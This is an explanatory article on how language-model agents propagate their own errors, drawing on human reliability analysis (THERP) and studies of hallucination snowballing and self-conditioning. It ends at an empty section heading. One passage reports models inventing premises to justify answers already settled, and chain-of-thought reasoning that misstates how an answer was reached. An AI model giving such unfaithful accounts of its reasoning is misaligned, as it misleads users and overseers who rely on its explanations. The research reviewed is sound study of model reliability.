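# How language-model agents propagate their own errors, and how dependent their successive steps are

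## How an agent reads its own output, and what dependence between actions means

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a language model repeatedly, each time showing it a record of what has happened so far, including the model's own earlier outputs. People use such agents to write and test software or to search large collections of documents, which can take hundreds of actions. Since each action starts from the record of the earlier ones, a mistake near the beginning can spoil much of what follows. This is called error propagation. The failure rate of single actions is enough to predict the failure rate of a long task only if mistakes are independent of one another. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the prediction also has to account for how strongly errors propagate. Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants met the same problem decades ago,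 and their vocabulary and formula for it can be applied to agents with some care.

### The context and the loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of an output x1, x2, …, xn after a starting text c is therefore a product:

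P(x1 | c) × P(x2 | c, x1) × … × P(xn | c, x1, …, xn−1)

Every token a model produces after the first depends on tokens it produced earlier. The model's *context* is the text it reads before producing its next output, including its own earlier outputs.

An agent puts this procedure inside a loop. The user states a task, and the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies an action for the surrounding program, such as running a command or opening a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result (the observation) to the context, and calls the model again. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the observation consists of the command's output, error messages and exit code (a number that signals success or failure), according to Daniel Vaughan's *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (2026). If the user refuses permission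 for a command, the model receives the refusal instead. The context lengthens with every pass, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and so exhaust the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one model call.

Codex also resends the full history at every pass. According to Daniel Vaughan, OpenAI chose this design for customers who cannot have their conversations stored on its servers. Because the model's parameters do not change during a task, an earlier action can affect a later one only through the resent history or through something it changed in the environment. For example, if an agent makes a bad edit to a file, the next test will run on the damaged file even if someone erases the edit from the history.

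A model uses its earlier output as evidence for its next output because training makes continuations probable when they fit the text before them. In most writing, a number given on one line is still in use on the next, and a model trained on such writing tends to continue from the number it finds. Markers in the context show whether a passage came from the model, the user or a tool, but not whether it is true. A file path that the model guessed may appear beside one that a directory listing returned, and nothing in the format forces the model to rely less on the guess. How much models discount their own earlier text has to be measured by experiment.

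A *step* is one model output that an assessor can judge right or wrong, such as a claim, a calculation or a tool call. A *run* is the full sequence of an agent's steps and observations on one task.

### Carried errors and fresh errors

Suppose that an agent keeps a running total and receives one new number at each turn.

| Turn | Number to add | Total the agent writes | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
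| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 25 | 76 | 67 |
| 4 | 18 | 94 | 85 |
| 5 | 11 | 106 | 96 |

At turn 3 the agent adds 25 to 42 and gets 76 instead of 67. This is a *fresh error*, a new mistake that is wrong even taking the earlier results as given. At turn 4 the agent correctly adds 18 to 76 and gets 94. This total is a *carried error*, a wrong result that follows correctly from an earlier wrong value or belief. Turn 5 contains both kinds, because the agent fails to get 105 when it adds 11 to 94, and the 94 was already nine too high.

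How dependent the steps in this run appear depends on how an assessor marks them. Someone who compares each total with the true total will find every turn from the third onward wrong, unless the agent corrects itself or a second slip happens to cancel the first. By this method, a wrong turn is almost always followed by another. Someone who checks each addition against the total it started from will find two errors, at turns 3 and 5, and no evidence yet that they are related. Both methods are legitimate. A user who needs the final total cares about the first, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model has become worse at adding needs the second.

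Researchers have built experiments on this pattern. In the running-sum task of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the model looks up a value in a dictionary and performs a two-digit addition at every turn, so only execution, not planning, can go wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that design, also describes an experiment in which Pai and Xian (2026) had a model carry an explicit state through 196 dependent tool calls and counted errors in the state separately from errors in the arithmetic. The tests in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* itself used a counter that the model wrote down and read back at each step. Extra blocks of text in the context hurt the counter far more than the local work of each step, so a model can lose track of its state while still doing each step's local work well.

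Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context, and it is distinct from both kinds of error. A carried error can occur without it, because even a model that adds perfectly will get a wrong total if it starts from a wrong one.

### Why one operator's actions are not independent

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) defines human reliability analysis as the predictive study of human errors, typically in safety-critical fields such as nuclear power. An analyst divides a job into small tasks, considers what might make each one harder or easier, and assigns it a human error probability, the chance that the person doing it will fail. These probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1, and for skilled actions they usually lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The oldest formal method is the Technique for Human Error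 Rate Prediction (THERP), which the psychologist Alan Swain introduced in 1962 and developed at Sandia Laboratories, at first for the assembly of nuclear weapons. Boring adds that analysts have no agreed standard for how finely to divide a job, which makes comparisons between methods unreliable. The same problem arises with agents, because one command that edits three files can count as one step or three, and the choice changes every error rate.

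Two tasks are independent if the chance of failing the second is the same whether or not the first has failed. In the 1980 draft of THERP's standard text, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann considered independence rare when one person does both tasks. Failing the first may directly affect the second by making it harder or leaving the person anxious. Both failures may also have a common cause, such as stress, poor skill or a fixed expectation of what the instruments will show. Swain and Guttmann did not try to separate direct effects from common causes in practice, because they thought nearly all influence of one human task on another passes through the person's own state of mind.

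*Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA* (Whaley, Boring and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes dependency more sharply from shared conditions. It reserves "dependency" for cases where one error makes another more likely, and classes otherwise unrelated errors produced by the same bad working conditions as shared conditions. This usage is safer for agents because a hard task can produce two errors in the same run without either influencing the other, so inferring dependence from the number of paired errors alone will overstate it. The paper traces dependence to the operators' mindset. Operators who misread a situation plan and act on that misreading, so their later actions look right to them, whereas operators who understand the situation but make a mistake in responding are likely to notice and correct it.

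The handbook's tax return example shows how much dependence can vary for a single person. Swain and Guttmann judge the dependence between the work and the check to be high when someone checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same direction. Adding the column upward instead lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like an 8 again. After a day's wait, the arithmetic is practically independent, but the person is likely to misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. If a client gives a tax firm a false but believable record of expenses, the firm's return will be wrong however well the firm calculates. The handbook treats this carried error as complete dependence.

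An error does not always lead to failure, because someone may catch it. *Recovery* is the removal of an error or its effect before it makes the task fail. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician tests a back-up diesel generator and has a 0.01 chance of forgetting to put it back into service. An inspector then has a 0.1 chance of missing the mistake, so the chance of an unrecovered error is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The 0.1 must be the chance that the inspector misses the mistake when the technician has made it. That chance may be much higher if the inspector shares the technician's assumptions, and Whaley and colleagues warn that a second checker with the operator's mindset is not truly independent.

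An error's consequences can also prompt recovery. Swain and Guttmann imagine a technician who has set up the test equipment wrongly, again with probability 0.01, and then uses it to check three instruments. The first appears to need adjustment, so the technician adjusts it. When the second does too, nine technicians in ten become suspicious and find the faulty set-up. The tenth goes on to misadjust all three, so the joint probability of the faulty set-up and three misadjusted instruments is 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. If the faulty set-up calls for large adjustments, nine in ten become suspicious at the first instrument, and only one in a hundred of the rest gets past the second. These figures are experienced analysts' judgements, not measurements, but it is plausible that errors with conspicuous effects are easier to stop than errors with small ones.

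### The THERP rule

Call failure on the first action F1 and failure on the second F2. The *basic error probability*, k, is the chance that the second action fails when the first has no influence on it. The *conditional error probability*, P(F2|F1), is the chance that it fails given that the first has failed. THERP has five levels of dependence with an equation for each, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single expression covers them all:

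P(F2|F1) = a + (1 − a)k

The *degree of dependence*, a, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets where the conditional error probability falls between k and 1. It can be read as the probability that the first failure makes the second action fail too. Otherwise the second action fails with its ordinary probability k, so the conditional error probability is a + (1 − a)k. THERP's equation for low dependence, (1 + 19k)/20, is this expression with a = 1/20. The table below gives the values for the five levels at k = 0.01, and its last column assumes that the first action also fails with probability 0.01.

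| Level of dependence | a | P(F2\|F1) | Chance that both fail (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

High dependence makes a double failure about fifty times as likely as independence does. When k is small, the conditional error probability is nearly equal to a, so making the second action ten times more reliable in isolation barely helps once the first has failed. Under high dependence, the probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5005. When k is large, the dependence levels differ less. At k = 0.25, Swain and Guttmann's table gives 0.29 for low dependence and 0.25 for none, and a small experiment would miss that difference. An agent on a difficult task may well have an error rate that high.

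The five values of a have less support than their long use suggests. Swain and Guttmann tried a logarithmic scale but dropped it because it made double failures look implausibly rare. They also dropped a scale with steps of roughly a quarter because it left too wide a gap between zero and low dependence. They kept the present values because the results seemed realistic to them, and called them interim. Yang and Park point out that analysts have applied the equations unchanged for more than four decades without a documented technical basis for the numbers, though a can be estimated from counts of failures. "High dependence" is therefore a point on a scale, and no experiment supports the claim that human operators' dependence falls at that point.

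The rule also makes two simplifications that fit an agent less well than a control room. THERP assumes that each action depends only on the one immediately before it, which the handbook admits is not entirely valid. An agent's context may hold the whole history, so an error at step 3 can directly affect step 40. The handbook also leaves out negative dependence, where a failure leads to more care in the next action, because it is rare in power plants. A clear error message from a tool might have that effect on an agent, and no value of a between 0 and 1 can express it.

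More recent work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies less on fixed levels of dependence. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second action, then uses those circumstances to recalculate the probability that the second action fails. The first failure may create extra work, leave people with a false picture of the situation, or use up resources that the second action needs. Agents have close counterparts to all three: a damaged file, a wrong total in the context, and tokens used on a wrong approach.

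It is an open question which single value of a, if any, describes an agent's successive steps, and any estimate of how often whole runs fail has to assume an answer. An agent resembles the single operator at the high end of THERP's scale in that the same model takes every step, in immediate succession and from one shared record. Analysts who use THERP assign a higher level of dependence when the crew is the same, the actions are close in time and there are no new cues. But many of an agent's steps do bring a new cue, in the form of an observation, and Whaley and colleagues stress that two actions by the same people, close together in time and place, can still be independent if they belong to unrelated tasks. The running sum is also hard to describe with a single value, because the totals in one run can give a value of a near 1 while the additions in the same run give a value near 0.

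## Recognising snowballed errors within one answer

Dependence between errors is easiest to study within a single answer, because the only new text in the context is the model's own output. *Hallucination snowballing* means making further false claims that fit an earlier false claim, including claims the model can recognise as false in isolation. The term comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced a simple test for such claims.

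### False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The last listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one named city to another. Every number was prime, none of the described senators existed and none of the requested journeys was possible. A model justifying a wrong answer therefore had to make a specific false claim, such as a false factorisation or a non-existent flight, which the researchers could check.

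GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. The product is actually 9685. Yet in a separate session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

This factorisation is a new error rather than one carried over from an earlier step. If 9677 were not prime, it would have factors, but they would not have to be 13 and 745, and the multiplication is wrong regardless of what came before it.

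The researchers applied the same test to all the false supporting claims. They extracted each claim, opened a new session without the earlier answer, and asked the model about it. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%, averaged over the three tasks. ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so it may have been unable to check many of them.

The test shows that GPT-4 usually had the knowledge to avoid the false claim, but it is weaker evidence that the wrong answer caused the claim. Every claim tested was false, so a model that tended to answer No to questions about divisibility would score well without calculating anything, and the test had no matching set of true claims to expose that tendency. The experiment also cannot measure a conditional error probability. No true statement can justify a wrong answer to these questions, so the design guaranteed a second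 false claim once a model had answered wrongly and begun to justify itself.

### Answering before working

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing under two conditions: the model states its answer before any reasoning, and the problem needs several successive steps. GPT-4's first token was Yes or No in 95.67% of cases and ChatGPT's in 98.40%. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, this is too little to test large numbers for primality or find routes through large networks. The first token of an answer to such a problem is therefore little better than a guess, but it stays in the context and the explanation has to fit it. The argument about computation does not cover the senator questions, which require a search of memory.

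Later experiments suggest that both conditions matter. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), the accuracy of models that write from left to right fell significantly when the prompt required the answer before the reasoning. Diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order, kept their accuracy. On simple fact checks, however, *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that the order made little difference, even for the left-to-right model Qwen3-8B. Putting the answer first seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the model has to work the answer out.

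Zhang and colleagues also added "Let's think step by step" to each question, so that the model would write its reasoning first. The table gives GPT-4's results out of 500 questions per task.

| Task | Wrong answers, direct question | False claim recognised | Wrong answers, step by step | False claim recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 442 | 417 | 21 | 20 |
| Primes | 374 | 346 | 37 | 35 |
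| Senators | 435 | 323 | 0 | – |

When the model reasoned before answering, it no longer opened with a guess, and the number of answers with a snowballed claim fell from 1,086 to 55 out of 1,500 (own calculation). An error in the reasoning could still spread. In a flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of city E when there were only two, then planned its route around the non-existent third, which it rejected in a separate session. About 95% of the answers that were still wrong contained a snowballed claim. This does not show that nearly every error spreads, because an error that the model corrected would usually have led to a right answer and so not been counted.

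A model may already have settled on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the final answers of five models, of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from their internal activations just before the reasoning began. On most tasks the predictor scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worse on logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the wrong answer, the models often supported it with invented premises, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. The push continued throughout the reasoning, so it may have produced some of these premises directly. In a reasoning model, the push seldom changed the answer, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar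 rationalising in frontier models, with and without thinking. Some answered No to both a comparison and its reverse, and changed their argument to fit.

Earlier text can also lead a model into error by association. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025), adding "he never watched the Lion King" to a passage about a singer made the model Olmo-7B more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. An assessor who looks only for claims that defend an earlier one will miss such errors.

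### Counting errors claim by claim

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026) measured how errors cluster in ordinary long answers, which questions designed to produce a false justification cannot show. The study tested models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families. A Claude model with web search split each answer into single factual claims and labelled each one supported or unsupported. No human checked a sample of the labels, and an unsupported claim may still be true if the search missed the evidence.

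Chakrabarti then took consecutive claims from four Qwen3 models' answers to open-ended factual prompts, and calculated how often an unsupported claim followed a supported claim and how often it followed another unsupported one. "Mixed" responses contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

| Model | All responses: after supported | All responses: after unsupported | Mixed responses: after supported | Mixed responses: after unsupported | Difference in mixed responses (own calculation) |
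|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

In mixed responses from Qwen3-8B, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The ratio of the two rates is 1.71, with a 95% interval of about 1.59 to 1.83 from 5,361 pairs. In a smaller test on 32 prompts, the ratio stayed above 1 at every model size even when the model always picked the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the higher rate after unsupported claims.

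The paper's title refers partly to this ratio growing with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. But larger models made fewer unsupported claims in both situations, and the difference between the two rates barely changed from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio rose because the rate after supported claims fell proportionally faster. The difference is the better measure of how many extra errors an error brings. A later section uses these rates to derive a third measure, the degree of dependence.

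### Bias, risk and the model's own uncertainty

To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares the model with a stronger one, called the oracle, at every token. The oracle is usually the largest model in the same family, so it can be wrong too. If the model gives a candidate token x the probability pM(x) and the oracle gives it pO(x), their disagreement is

δ(x) = log pM(x) − log pO(x)

Averaging over candidates in proportion to the model's own probabilities gives

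mean of δ² = (mean of δ)² + variance of δ

The mean of δ is the bias, the model's average disagreement with the oracle. The variance of δ is the risk, which measures how much the disagreement varies across candidates.

Suppose the model is about to name a person's college and gives two colleges a probability of 0.5 each. If the oracle gives them 0.8 and 0.2, δ is −0.47 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the bias is 0.22 and the risk 0.48. If the oracle also gives them 0.5 each, the bias and the risk are both zero. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, so the risk cannot be calculated from its probabilities alone.

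Once the program has picked a college, that choice is part of the context. The rest of the name and the sentence are then easy to predict, whether or not the college is right, so the model's uncertainty soon falls back. Chakrabarti measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. Entropy jumped at the start of the first unsupported claim and lost half of that rise within one token. The bias took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to lose half of its rise, and the square root of the risk took 3.4 to 4.6. Chakrabarti concludes that the remaining risk helps produce the next error while the model appears confident.

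Lingering risk could connect two claims in the same sentence, but it is a less convincing link between separate sentences. In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote about one claim every 30 tokens (own calculation), and a spike with a half-life of 4.4 tokens has almost vanished by then. After the spike, the square root of the risk settled at 0.82, slightly above its level of 0.75 before the error, and entropy rose by a similar proportion, from 0.57 to 0.63.

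The same account predicts that detectors based on the model's own uncertainty will miss snowballed errors. One such detector, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.255 on the first unsupported claim in a series and 0.167 on those that followed directly. Across the four Qwen3 models, there were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first ones, so a detector tuned to first errors would miss a disproportionate share of the later ones.

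However, a low score does not necessarily mean that the model has become confident in the false claim. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the original prompt, many of which may never have mentioned the detail it concerns. If none of the 25 supports or contradicts a claim, its semantic entropy is zero. The detector can still be useful in other settings. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, found it the most accurate of seven methods on long reasoning traces, at 79%, although it could take two hours to process one input of about 1,000 tokens.

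### Reducing the risk while the model writes

Chakrabarti also tried to show that risk causes later errors. The oracle ran alongside the model, and a program intervened whenever the model gave an unusually low probability to the oracle's top choice. For two tokens, the program altered the model's probabilities so that δ varied less but kept the same mean, and then the model continued freely. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models, including a drop from 0.346 to 0.128 for Qwen3-8B. Settings meant to increase the variance helped little or not at all in the four Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would have helped.

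The result supports the idea that risk contributes to errors, but it does not isolate the effect of one error on the next. The program intervened about 16 times per answer for Qwen3-8B, so it could have prevented new errors throughout the text. The samples were small, at about 20 starting answers for each Qwen3 model, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model at every token, so Chakrabarti presents the reductions as an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

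In a narrower experiment, Chakrabarti changed only the text between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. The comparison is weak because Chakrabarti selected answers in which the second claim was unsupported, so the original failure rate was 100%. Rewriting from the same point without the intervention would also have produced some supported claims. In mixed responses from Qwen3-8B, half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported, while the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of that model's second errors. Chakrabarti used the same random numbers in both versions, which limits chance differences but does not remove them. A random change of equal size would have been a better comparison.

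### Topic difficulty as a rival explanation

An obscure topic or any other hard task can produce several errors in one answer even if none of them affects another. Chakrabarti's restriction to mixed responses excludes answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong. For Qwen3-8B, this narrows the gap from 0.23 versus 0.65 to 0.29 versus 0.50.

This restriction has a side effect, because it selects answers by their errors. In a mixed answer with only two claims, an unsupported first claim must come before a supported second one. More generally, suppose that each answer has n independent claims and that each is unsupported with probability p. In mixed answers, the chance that the next claim is unsupported is then

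after an unsupported claim: (p² − pⁿ) / (p − pⁿ)

after a supported claim: p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹)

With p = 0.3, these come to 0.300 and 0.327 for eight claims, and to 0.23 and 0.59 for three (own calculations). The selection by itself makes one error appear to reduce the chance of another, slightly in answers of eight claims and strongly in short ones. This lowers the measured dependence, so it cannot have created the gap that Chakrabarti found.

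Differences in difficulty among the mixed answers could have created the gap between the two rates. Suppose a model makes unsupported claims 10% of the time on three quarters of its topics and 70% of the time on the other quarter. Each answer has eight claims, and no claim influences another. In the mixed answers, a claim will then be unsupported with probability 0.28 after a supported claim and 0.49 after an unsupported one (own calculation). These are almost exactly the rates for Qwen3-8B. The two rates therefore cannot rule out difficulty as the explanation, though the example does not show that difficulty explains the real data.

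Difficulty can also change within an answer. In Chakrabarti's fitted results for the same kind of prompt, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rises by 153% from the start to the end of a response, from 11% to about 28%. Snowballing would produce such a rise, but so would stating the best-known facts first. Neighbouring claims are also likely to concern the same part of a topic, so they may be similarly difficult.

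Chakrabarti sampled 25 answers to each prompt, so comparing claims only within the same prompt would have removed differences between topics. An even better test would replace an early false claim with a true one and let the model continue from both versions. Studies of errors across turns need the same kind of comparison.

### Models that think before answering

Chakrabarti switched thinking off in every model. Thinking is text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Such models are usually trained with rewards for correct final results. Thinking helps with the kind of problem that Zhang and colleagues used. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) reports accuracy on hard graph problems, such as finding connections between points, of 96% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 79% for DeepSeek V3, the model it was trained from. But thinking is also the model's own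 output, and errors in it can spread.

Nobody appears to have repeated Chakrabarti's count of claim pairs with thinking switched on. The closest study of errors that models make unprompted is by Lu and colleagues, who asked about technical standards for the internet and traced false claims through the thinking text. When the model gave a false answer to a question based on correct facts, its thinking contained an average of 6.7 false claims of its own. It adopted 46% of them, corrected 42% and rejected 13%. Thinking that led to a correct answer contained an average of only 0.7 false claims, but the model adopted 74% of those. In this sample, successful runs had fewer false claims, and there is no sign that the model handled each one better.

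Expressions of doubt in a model's thinking were a poor sign that it had corrected an error. Phrases such as "but wait" appeared an average of 28 times in the thinking that led to these false answers and 13 times in the thinking that led to correct ones. When the researchers edited the thinking to correct an error, the models accepted 72% of the edits but reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases.

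In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger causal evidence from competition mathematics. They took correct solutions, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and put the remaining text at the start of the model's thinking. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct text and 28.5% with the altered text. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The altered number caused the drop, but a model that copies it produces a carried error, so the experiment does not show how often one mistake causes new ones.

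Reasoning models can also recognise a bad line of thought and still follow it. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a passage that solved an unrelated problem. The larger models almost always identified it as irrelevant, but they often continued it when it was placed at the start of their own thinking. They were much worse at recognising passages that tackled the right problem but made mistakes. The separate-session test will therefore miss snowballed errors that are hard to verify, so a model's failure to reject a claim in that test does not prove that the claim arose independently.

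*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Reasoning models often reach the correct answer despite an error inserted into their thinking. Training on inserted errors does not seem to be a simple way to strengthen this ability. Zhang and colleagues had suggested training models on wrong solutions followed by a retraction, but *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on even a wide range of plausible inserted errors was not enough to produce self-correction.

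*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 newer models on science and programming questions accompanied by either true or false background statements. False statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Within the Qwen3 family, the drop grew from 2.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 10.8 at 235 billion, so greater size did not protect against false context. However, the researchers supplied the false statements, and a statement in the user's question may influence a model more than one it has just written.

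## Testing whether earlier mistakes cause later ones

In long tasks, a language model's error rate per step often rises as the run goes on. This has three main explanations. The later steps may be harder. The context also gets longer, and long contexts reduce accuracy on many tasks even when they contain no mistakes. The model may also be self-conditioning, meaning that its earlier errors make new ones more likely. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using records of ordinary runs, because late steps always come with long contexts and the runs with the most earlier errors tend to be the hardest.

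A rising error rate can wrongly suggest that earlier mistakes cause later ones, as an experiment in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* illustrates. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, went through a ledger of 400 records, one per step. If a record's code had appeared before, the model had to flag a duplicate. Otherwise it wrote a running count, copied the code and added two numbers. The chance of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. But duplicates of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier occurred only late in the run, and the model missed these more often. For duplicates of records from 5 or 40 steps earlier, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after. It also began to flag new codes as duplicates, perhaps because it had seen more codes to confuse them with. Self-conditioning cannot explain why the error rate rose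 even among steps with no earlier error of any kind, but this comparison rests on only five late errors on each of two machines.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by editing the history to change only whether the earlier answers are right, while keeping the task, the step and the length of the context the same. Any difference in accuracy at that step must then come from the earlier answers.

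### The running-sum experiment

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used this method. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. The dictionary stays in the context throughout. At each turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's value to the running total and writes only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

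The researchers checked each update against the total just before it, even if that total was wrong, so their measure counts only new errors, not errors carried over from earlier updates.

All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of the runs by Qwen3-32B, the best of them, were still error-free after 15 turns. Error-free runs would become rarer over time even at a constant error rate, but the accuracy of single updates also fell. Models could look up values or add numbers almost perfectly over long sequences when they had no total to maintain, so neither operation was difficult in itself.

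To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers were correct, any fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 was due to the length of the context. Any further fall when some of the earlier answers were wrong was due to self-conditioning.

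They found both effects. With a correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, but larger models lost less accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, were nearly perfect. But when the history contained a larger share of errors that appeared to be the model's own, accuracy at turn 100 fell in every model, including the largest.

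The researchers also report that self-conditioning increases with model size. This finding is less certain, because a model that is nearly perfect when its history is correct can lose more accuracy than one that already makes many errors.

The experiment is strong evidence that errors in the history can cause new ones, but it does not directly give a conditional error probability. The researchers varied the error rate of the whole history, and a 99-turn history in which a quarter of the turns are wrong contains about 25 errors. The effect of a single error just before a step could be much smaller.

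### Why a model might continue its own errors

The researchers attribute self-conditioning to the model's training to continue text, since a page of sums that contains several mistakes is more likely to contain another than a page with none. They compare it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. In the running-sum task, a few worked examples at the start show the model what to do. The earlier turns serve as further examples, and if many of their totals are wrong, the model learns that totals need not be correct. Larger models are better at in-context learning, which would explain why increasing model size does not reduce self-conditioning.

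Exposure bias, an older idea, also implies that errors will lead to more errors. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out that a language model learns to predict the next word from correct earlier words, but in use it predicts from words it generated itself. One bad word can create a context unlike any in training, where the model is more likely to choose badly again. To address this, they had the model generate text during training and rewarded it for the quality of the whole sequence, an early use of reinforcement learning on language models.

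Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put limits on the damage. Let ε be the model's average error per step when all the earlier text is correct, and T the number of steps. If earlier errors do no harm, the total error is Tε. In the worst case, each error spoils all the steps after it, so that

Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

For 100 steps and ε = 0.01, the limits are 1 and 100 errors (own calculation), a range too wide to show how serious exposure bias is. When Arora and colleagues measured it in a small GPT-2 model, the total error grew almost as fast as the square of the length. The total error was 61% above the lower limit when the model always chose the most probable token, and 39% above when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. "Error" here means disagreement with another version of GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia articles, not false statements.

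He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached the opposite conclusion with an early form of history replacement. They gave a model the start of a Wikipedia article, followed by either the article's own next passage or one the model had written, and compared what it wrote next. Real text improved the scores by less than 1%, and the gain hardly grew as the passage lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Even after a passage of shuffled words, the model returned to writing reasonable sentences. But the scores measured fluency and variety, and a model can recover its fluency while still relying on a false statement. The running-sum task has a right answer at every turn, so it can reveal failures these scores would miss.

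A history containing mistakes could cause further mistakes because it is unfamiliar to the model (exposure bias) or because the model picks up the pattern of errors and continues it (in-context learning). The results for the largest models fit in-context learning better, since these models handle a long correct history almost perfectly but still continue the errors in a wrong one.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides some evidence on the internal mechanism. Armstrong asked 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the first answer as Yes or No, so the two versions of each conversation differed by a single token, and any change in the probability of the second answer must come from the first. Most of this influence passed through one direction in the model's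 activations, which was shared across all topics. Removing variation along that direction left at most 17% of the influence in any model, while removing variation along a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models.

The influence sometimes worked against consistency. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, moving the activations towards Yes on the first question made Yes less likely on 96% of the second questions. The experiment shows that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones, but not how many errors result, because many of Armstrong's questions have no definite answer and thinking was off.

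### Whether thinking removes the effect

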